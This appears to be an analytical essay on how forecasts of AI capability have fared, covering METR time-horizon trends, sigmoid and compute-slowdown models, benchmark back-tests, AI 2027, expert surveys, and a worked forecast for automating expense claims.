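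The single sigmoid looks far better, but it is the only curve in the table that the researchers fitted by minimising this error. The last row shows how much the fitting method matters. The curve in that row becomes an ordinary exponential like METR's when its reasoning part is set to zero, so its best version cannot be worse than METR's. Yet its error is eight times as large, because Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part curves to the models' successes and failures on tasks, not to the horizons. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, that their curves have more parameters, and that they tested every curve on the data they had fitted it to. Their stated aim was to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible.

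Later data can test a sigmoid's predicted ceiling, which is twice its height at the turning point. GPT-5 came out two months after this curve's turning point of 6 June 2025 and had a horizon of 138 minutes on the tasks used for the fit. The curve was presumably a little lower in June, so its ceiling is at most about 4.6 hours.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but this does not clearly exceed the ceiling once changes in METR's tasks are taken into account. METR measured Opus 4.6 on its revised tasks, which had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion brings it to about seven hours, which is within the wide confidence interval that Cotra reported for Opus 4.6. Later models clearly exceeded the adjusted ceiling. One released in April 2026 had an estimated horizon of 17.4 hours, although METR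 considers figures above 16 unreliable. METR's November update put recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a work week, more than five times the adjusted ceiling. Changes in the tasks are very unlikely to account for a gap that large.

### Base ability multiplied by reasoning

Ge and colleagues' second model comes with an explanation. They suggest that language models improved exponentially while developers could cheaply add data and parameters, and that this growth then flattened because further scaling cost too much. Reasoning arrived just in time to keep the overall trend going. In simplified form,

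horizon = constant × base × (1 + weight × reasoning)

where base and reasoning are each a sigmoid in the release date, and reasoning counts only for models trained to reason. The fitted turning points are 21 November 2024 for the base and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

Such a product can look exponential for a long time. Suppose better base models raise the horizon from 1 minute to 10 over two years and then stall. Reasoning then multiplies the horizon by another 10 over the next two years. On a logarithmic chart, the four years look like one roughly straight line from 1 minute to 100. A third invention of the same size would extend the line to 1,000 minutes. Without one, the line would go flat, and forecasters could not have predicted this from its earlier shape.

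The paper also proves a theorem about a simpler case, a product of k equal sigmoids with evenly spaced turning points. The result is easiest to see from growth rates. A single sigmoid σ(x) grows at a proportional rate of 1 − σ(x), which is close to 1 long before the turning point, one half at the turning point and close to 0 long after. Multiplying quantities adds their proportional growth rates, so the product's rate is roughly the number of sigmoids that have not yet reached their turning points. With four sigmoids, it falls from about 4 to 3, 2, 1 and then almost 0.

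The theorem describes growth that slows at every turning point, rather than steady growth followed by a sudden stop. Growth stays steady only if a new source of progress begins whenever an old one runs out, as reasoning does in the fitted model. Ge and colleagues read METR's trend as implicitly assuming that breakthroughs will keep arriving. They say statistics cannot settle whether this will happen, and leave the question to experts in the field.

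The fitted version has not done well. At its turning point in June 2026, the reasoning part was at half its ceiling and the base part was past half of its own. Neither can more than double after that, so the horizon can never exceed four times its June value. A limit of about twice that value is more likely, because the base part should have been close to its ceiling by then. The paper notes that this model and METR's exponential give similar projections until early July 2026. With a seven-month doubling time, GPT-5's 138 minutes grows to just under seven hours by that date, or about ten hours after the 55% adjustment. This puts the likely ceiling at about 20 hours and the highest possible one at about 40.

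A work-week horizon in September 2026, only three months after the turning point, is about double the likely ceiling and close to the limit. The timing is also wrong. A sigmoid's percentage growth has fallen to half its early rate by its turning point, so progress should have slowed noticeably during the first half of 2026. Instead, the rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra fits a steady doubling time of three and a half to four months, although Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks in between.

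Some evidence also counts against the claim that base ability had flattened by late 2024. In Ryan Greenblatt's tests of mathematics without written reasoning, the best time horizon doubled roughly every nine months up to Claude Opus 4.5, a year after the supposed turning point. A sigmoid past that point can double only once more. But these tests covered mathematics, and base ability at software may have progressed differently.

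METR's original exponential and the product of sigmoids gave nearly the same projections until July, and both were too low. The 2026 data count against the particular curves that each side drew, but they don't refute the argument about breakthroughs. The weakness of that argument is that almost any result can be made to fit it. If progress continues, a defender can say that GPT-6 contained a breakthrough, because nobody has defined in advance what would count as one.

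### How earlier trend forecasts turned out

A back-test fits a forecasting method to earlier data and checks how well it predicts later data. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) back-tested METR's trend in *The Customer Is the Builder*, a study of whether companies will use coding agents to build software they now buy. They fitted the trend using only record-setting models released before late February 2025, when Anthropic previewed its coding agent. All eight later record-setters had longer horizons than the trend predicted, and the median ratio of measured to predicted horizon was 3.6.

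A factor of 3.6 is about 1.8 doublings, so a forecaster using the long-run doubling time of 196 days would have been a year late. Errors in the human times are unlikely to explain this, since they barely affected the doubling time in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. Malo and colleagues point out that a change in the mix of tasks could explain some of the miss.

They then refitted the trend with data up to April 2026, in two versions that differ only in the year the data start. With models since 2023, the horizon doubles every 129 days and reaches a work week in December 2026 and a work month (167 hours) in September 2027. With models since 2019, those dates become November 2027 and November 2028. At 80% success, the two fits reach a work month in September 2028 and August 2030. By METR's November account, GPT-6 Astra reached a work week when it came out in September 2026, about three months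 before the date from the faster trend and 14 months before the date from the slower one.

The ECI back-test sounds more reassuring. Ho and colleagues extended the trend in their capability scores from September 2024, and it "slightly underestimated" progress over the following year. They chose the least favourable date they could, because every model that set a record after it was a reasoning model. Their best-fitting break in the trend is in April 2024, when growth rises from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

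This slight error and the factor of 3.6 are probably the same miss on different scales. Ho and colleagues give a formula for converting their scores to time horizons, in minutes:

time horizon = e^(3.69 × score − 4.58)

A year of growth at 0.69 units instead of 0.35 leaves a gap of about 0.34 units, a third of the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. In the formula, an extra 0.34 units makes the time horizon about 3.5 times as long. A forecast that is only slightly off on the capability scale can therefore be far off about how long a job an agent can take on.

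Detecting a change of pace as it happens is also difficult. Ho and colleagues simulated data in which progress suddenly doubled in speed, and their method usually detected the change within two or three months. But when they simulated data with no change, the method still indicated an acceleration 38% of the time on average, so a single detection is weak evidence on its own.

### Forecasts of agent benchmarks

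Published forecasts are a fairer test than back-tests, because the forecaster could not have seen the answer. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) compared six ways to predict benchmark scores. Each starts from either a model's release date or its training compute. Two predict the score directly with a sigmoid. The other four first predict a general measure of ability with a straight line, and then convert that into a score with a sigmoid. The measure is either the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, or the single factor that best explains differences between models across many benchmarks.

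They back-tested all six on 38 models and six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The typical errors, in percentage points, were:

| Route to the score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the shared factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Combining the shared factor with release dates did best, but few of the newest models had results on all the necessary benchmarks. The researchers therefore used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast scores for January 2026 on three agent benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench. Cybench uses problems from professional hacking competitions. RE-Bench, made by METR, uses open-ended machine-learning engineering tasks, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a human expert's result gets 1. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*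 gives the best scores at the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Forecast with a simple harness | Forecast with the best public harnesses | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.13 |

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 6 points too high, and the one for Cybench was 16 points too low. For RE-Bench, Pimpale and colleagues expected models to match the human expert around December 2026, and a model did so at least a year earlier. That result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, so stronger models may have done better. Their 95% interval for the date ran from August 2025 to May 2033. It contained the actual date, but an interval of nearly eight years would be little help for planning.

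They expected SWE-bench Verified scores to reach 90% around March 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 85.1% in April and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.2% in July, so the date was right to within a few months. Their forecast of 87% for the end of 2025 was too high, perhaps partly because it was at the ceiling of what models had achieved collectively. All the models that Epoch AI had run by then had together solved 87% of the problems at least once, so a single model would have had to solve as many as all of them combined to meet the forecast.

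The choice of harness affected the forecasts more than any statistical choice did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the researchers' simple harness, compared with 62.2% in the best public one. As a result, the forecasts for the two harnesses differ by 33 percentage points for the same benchmark and date. A company choosing an agent would need to know which harness's results apply to the product it can buy.

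Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because nearly all their data came from models trained before reasoning took off. The forecasts did prove too low on two of the three benchmarks. The horizon trend, the ECI trend and these forecasts all used data from before or just after the arrival of reasoning models, so they largely missed the same event. Their errors therefore don't show that trend forecasts of AI are usually too low. A forecast fitted only to the fast years since 2024 could be too high if those years turn out to be unusual.

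### If compute grows more slowly

Fitting a curve to release dates assumes that whatever drove past progress will continue. In the table of back-tests, forecasts based on release dates were mostly more accurate than those based on training compute, probably because release dates also reflect improvements in algorithms. But a forecast based on dates cannot show what would happen if developers ran short of money or chips, because time would pass at the same rate either way.

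Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, try to answer that question. Their argument has three steps:

1. The time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. An algorithm that is twice as good is worth as much as twice the compute.
2. Better algorithms come from experiments, and experiments also take compute. Ideas may get harder to find, so the compute spent on experiments has to keep growing for algorithms to improve at a steady rate.
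3. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of all research compute, both sources of progress grow in proportion to the total.

Together these give

growth of horizon = e × (1 + r) × growth of research compute

Here e is the percentage increase in the horizon from 1% more effective compute, and r is the percentage improvement in algorithms from 1% more compute for experiments. Both horizons and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so the researchers infer that the multiplier e × (1 + r) is constant. With a constant multiplier, horizon growth halves if compute growth halves.

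For example, suppose research compute goes from quadrupling every year to doubling. Its growth on a logarithmic scale halves, so a seven-month doubling time for horizons becomes 14 months. Going from a horizon of a work week to one of a work month requires about two doublings, so it would take 29 months instead of 14.

To test the first step, the researchers compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the training method stays the same and only the compute changes. On a logarithmic chart, the horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line, and one shared slope explained about 91% of the variation within the families. Correcting for models with an inefficient balance of size and data raised this to 95%. The slope of 0.454 means that ten times as much training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. However, the data cover only two families,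 the researchers estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the line flattens somewhat at the top.

They then applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. Under these projections, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years.

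A slowdown delays harder milestones more because they require more doublings after it begins. If the doubling time goes from seven months to 14, each later doubling takes an extra seven months. A milestone two doublings beyond the start of the slowdown comes 14 months late, and one six doublings beyond it comes three and a half years late. The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon, so it needs more doublings after the slowdown begins to reach the same milestone. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, delays are longer still, and a one-week horizon comes seven years late instead of two.

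The model leaves out the possibility that AI systems will do the research themselves. It assumes that compute for experiments, rather than labour, limits how fast algorithms improve. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves AI ever faster without more chips. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers, whose number at OpenAI has been growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But if AI agents made effective research labour grow tenfold a year, the same formula implies that this would make up for most of the loss. Economists discussing METR's findings at Anthropic disagree about whether labour can replace compute to that extent.

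Horizon growth has sped up since the paper was published, contrary to one of its premises. The doubling time has fallen from about seven months to fewer than four, and GPT-6 Astra reached a horizon of one work week more than a year earlier than even the paper's undelayed trend predicted. If horizon growth were strictly proportional to compute growth, compute growth would have to have nearly doubled too. The companies do not publish enough to rule this out, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration it found at Anthropic.

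The multiplier must therefore have risen, at least for a while. If the rise lasts, halving compute growth would lengthen the doubling time from 3.6 months to about seven, which is the old trend. If the rise came from moving compute into RL, which developers can do only once, progress may slow to the old rate even without a chip shortage, and a shortage would slow it further.

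## Forecasts by people and scenario models

A person forecasting AI can use information that a fitted curve leaves out, such as a company's plans or a suspicion that a test is faulty. Enough forecasts have now reached their target dates to check how much this helps.

### What AI 2027 predicted

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes in detail how AI might become superhuman by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. For 2025 and 2026, the scenario relies heavily on extending straight lines through past data, and it includes numbers that others can check.

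| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| 65% on OSWorld, August 2025 | 61.4% on 29 September 2025, about 70% on 3 October |
| 80% on OSWorld by a public model, April 2026 | 75.0% in March 2026, 83.4% by early June |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| $18 billion annualised revenue for the leading company, end of 2025 | About $20 billion |
| $38 billion for the leading company, September 2026 | About $65 billion |

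Both OSWorld forecasts came true only a month or two late, but the scenario referred to the original test and the results come from the repaired one. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) treats the two as interchangeable, although the repair raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by about eight points and lowered Operator's by about seven. A reader replied that the best score on the original test was probably only about 56% at the time. Epoch AI reports that the maintainers later changed another 10% of the task instructions. The first forecast may therefore have missed by more than the table shows.

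The coding forecast was clearly too high. It implied a gain of 13 points in a few months, but the best model gained two or three.

The AI Futures Project scores its AI 2027 scenario by pace, where 50% means that progress has taken twice as long as in the scenario. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace at about 65%. By August 2026, its estimate was 70 to 90%. These averages depend on how one groups the predictions, since seven of the 15 in the first grading concerned computing power.

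The scenario was also faster than its authors' median expectation. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AI to reach that level, but thought a later date more likely than not, because delays can be much longer than time savings. If each of ten steps most often takes a month but occasionally takes six, a scenario that gives every step its most likely time lasts ten months, but the real project usually takes longer.

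### How Ajeya Cotra's forecast went out of date

In January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. A month later, in Planned Obsolescence (2026), she called this forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours.

She had started from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours. It came out roughly 400 days before the end of 2026, and the doubling time makes an enormous difference over that period:

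| Doubling time | Data behind it | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | Models since 2019 | 21 hours |
| 131 days | Models since 2023 | 42 hours |
| 89 days | Models since 2024 | 113 hours |

Cotra's median corresponds to a doubling time of about 177 days. She knew that progress might have sped up but was unsure whether this would last, so she added only a few hours to the long-run trend. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours in February. That estimate was very uncertain, but Cotra also had other evidence, including agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months.

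Her revised forecast may be too high. METR's November update estimated GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a work week, which is at the top of her January range. If time horizons doubled every 3.6 months from the model's release in September, they would reach about 85 hours by the end of December, between her two forecasts. METR has also changed its tasks since January, so neither forecast can be tested exactly.

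In January, her median forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index at the end of the year was 169, but Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November. As with the earlier trend forecasts, her error was modest on the index and large when measured in hours.

METR's staff had made similar forecasts around the end of 2025. Ten of them gave an average probability of 29% that the horizon would pass 32 hours by the end of 2026, and twelve gave 68% for 16 hours. Both seem to have happened. The Brier score, a common way to grade such forecasts, is

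(probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The staff's averages score 0.50 and 0.10. Two closely related questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but they show that people who measured time horizons for a living also expected slower growth.

### Surveys and panels

At the start of 2025, AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, asked 421 people to predict that year's results. Most had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI helped score the answers.

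| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

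The forecasters correctly expected fast progress, and two of their five benchmark medians were almost exactly right. Pimpale and colleagues' statistical forecasts of 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench had nearly the same errors as the forecasters' predictions, so human judgement doesn't seem to have added much on those two benchmarks.

The revenue error was larger. Threefold growth was at the high end of what people expected, but revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold. The survey's starting figure was also out of date, but even from the correct figure of $6.4 billion, threefold growth would have given only $19.2 billion.

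People who expected human-level AI before 2030 made forecasts about as accurate as those of people who expected it later. Accuracy over one year is therefore weak evidence for anyone's views about the 2030s. AI Digest opened another survey for 2026, which nobody can fully score until the year ends.

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel collects forecasts from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compares the panel's forecasts with results up to October 2026. Most panellists expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, but the two companies passed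 $100 billion in July. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, was more optimistic than most, but he still predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. They reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Todd found that superforecasters and the public were the least accurate, experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His comparison is informal, and he discusses only some of the panel's questions.

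The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. An AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, in November 2026.

Experts, forecasters and trend lines have therefore mostly underestimated progress. Averaging their predictions would not have helped much, because nearly all of them used data that included few or no reasoning models. However, the scenario, the survey and the statistical forecast all overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, and the survey also overestimated public concern. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

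### How the AI Futures Model produces a date

The AI Futures Project also has a numerical model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). In its three stages, AI first automates coding, then automates research taste (judgement about which experiments are worth running), and then improves itself much faster than people could improve it.

The end of the first stage is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the model's original version, a time horizon leads to a date as follows:

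1. The forecaster chooses the time horizon that an Automated Coder would have.
2. The model uses past results to estimate how much effective compute an AI needs to reach that horizon.
3. It projects the growth of effective compute from trends in chips, researchers and AI's own help with research. The Automated Coder arrives when the projection reaches the required level.
4. The simulation continues as AI takes over more of the research, which speeds up progress and brings the later milestones closer.

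The first two steps contain the most influential guesses. Suppose the horizon is now 40 hours, the next doubling takes four months, and an Automated Coder needs a horizon of about 20 working years. That is ten doublings away, or 40 months at a constant rate. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the total falls to

4 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) / 0.1 ≈ 26 months.

If each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, the total time rises to 64 months. Past data can hardly distinguish these cases. If the required horizon is only 15 working months, a constant doubling time reaches it in 24 months.

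METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing the corresponding assumption in the real model can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The paper replaces that model's 33 parameters with eight. A simpler model is easier to check but still depends on guesses about how research works.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged that nobody knows which time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The simple version is

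uplift after t months = 1 + (uplift now − 1) × 2^(t/T)

where T is the time in which the extra speed doubles. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 in August, a doubling time of five months, and a requirement of 20. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. With a present uplift of 1.2 instead, the date moves to about May 2029.

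This method avoids relying on an unclear target, but its starting point is poorly measured. Anthropic's staff surveys gave an uplift of 4, while METR's second trial of programmers gave raw figures between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low.

After weighing the model's results and its weaknesses, the three forecasters gave these dates for the Automated Coder, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development:

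| August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Although they worked together from the same evidence, their medians span more than two years. Their forecasts have also moved both later and earlier. The December 2025 model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, he moved it to November 2027.

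The largest change came in the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November, after METR's investigation of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also see a 35 to 65% chance that AI capable of automating all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

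The forecasters read METR's findings as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which would put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given this less than a 4% chance. In the simulations that matched it, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

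The February 2027 estimate deserves less weight than the simpler estimates. If a model gave an observation a very low probability, the few simulations that match it may have unusual settings, and the model itself may be wrong. The authors discuss what the model might have missed. The 1.7 figure also depends on METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. With METR's lower estimate of a 1.4-fold acceleration overall, the same share would give 1.3.

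### What sceptics expect

The strongest argument for slower automation is that agents may not learn on the job as well as employees do, even as their test scores keep rising. An employee who files an expense claim wrongly finds out what the finance department wants and seldom repeats the mistake. After a year she knows dozens of such rules, most of them unwritten. An agent's parameters don't change as it works, so it has to rely on notes, which may omit the detail that matters. Tests made up of separate tasks don't measure this difference because each task starts afresh.

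State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) makes a forecast that, if correct, would answer much of this objection. It predicts that after a month of real work for customers, an agent will fail half as often on unfamiliar tasks, with no change to its underlying model. By State of AI Report's own count, 33 of its 69 earlier forecasts came fully true, but a hit rate means little without knowing how difficult the predictions were.

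A second argument is that RL will be less effective on work that is hard to check, so agents will stay much worse at it. Some evidence supports such a gap. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons are about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check as on METR's suite, where its author had expected a factor of four. On typical internal tasks at AI companies, horizons are a third to a half as long as on METR's. A 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks would mean 800 hours on the most checkable work and 13 to 20 hours on the companies' own. However, the second gap did not seem to be growing quickly, which suggests that agents are behind on harder-to-check work but still improving at it.

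A third reason for doubt is that companies deploy AI slowly, because they have to reorganise work, give agents access and decide who is responsible for mistakes. By Todd's figures, AI assisted with only 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, but that was more than most LEAP panellists had expected. AI companies' revenue has also grown faster than almost anyone predicted, although customers can spend a great deal on a tool long before it changes national statistics.

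Few sceptics have published forecasts that others can grade. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) is a partial exception. It predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving". METR's findings at Anthropic already count somewhat against the second prediction, but "meaningfully" is vague enough that this is open to dispute.

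Some leaders of AI companies expect general intelligence soon, but they do not all define it the same way. In October 2026, The Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, expected it within two to three years. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity, which hardly any person could do. On 25 November his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 above 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg. Legg means an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, a much lower standard, so both forecasts could be right even if his milestone comes years before Hassabis's.

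Changing the definition of a milestone can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a survey of AI researchers. Their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Different wordings of the same definition changed the answers by 10 to 15 years. The review also finds that experts with the same definitions and information still disagree, so clearer definitions would resolve only some of the disagreement.

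### A worked forecast

The expense claim example shows how to turn this evidence into a forecast that someone can check. The numbers below are rough, and the main purpose is to make each assumption explicit.

1. **Name the task and the reliability.** The question is when a publicly available agent will complete 90% of a company's travel claims, with every field and attachment correct and no human help. People should check the results, because a faulty checking program could make 90% impossible to reach. The claims are about as hard as the tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

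2. **Take a base trend.** Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, completed 31.4% of those tasks, which is odds of 0.46. A 90% success rate is odds of 9, about 20 times as high. On METR's curve with GPT-5's slope of 0.81, each doubling of the time horizon multiplies the odds by 2^0.81, or 1.75. The agent therefore needs about 5.3 doublings. At four months each, this takes 21 months and gives April 2028.

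3. **Widen the range for the task mix.** Real claims may come with vaguer instructions than the test does, or they may be more repetitive and therefore easier. If the suitable horizon is three times shorter or longer, the date moves by 1.6 doublings, or about six months, in either direction. The slope is uncertain too. At 0.6 instead of 0.81, the agent needs 7.2 doublings, which moves the date to about December 2028.

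4. **Adjust for inputs.** If growth in compute slows and the doubling time lengthens to seven months, the central date becomes August 2029. If AI speeds up research and the doubling time falls to three months, it becomes November 2027. Delays can be longer than time savings, so the median should be later than the central calculation. A reasonable forecast might be a 15% chance by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030.

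5. **Set a date for checking.** By July 2027, a four-month doubling time implies a success rate of about 71%, and a seven-month one implies about 55%. The company could test the best agent on 200 claims that month, enough to measure the rate to within about seven points either way. A result near 71% would support the central date, and one near 55% would move it to 2029. At the end of 2027 and again in 2028 and 2030, the forecaster can calculate a Brier score for each of the three probabilities.
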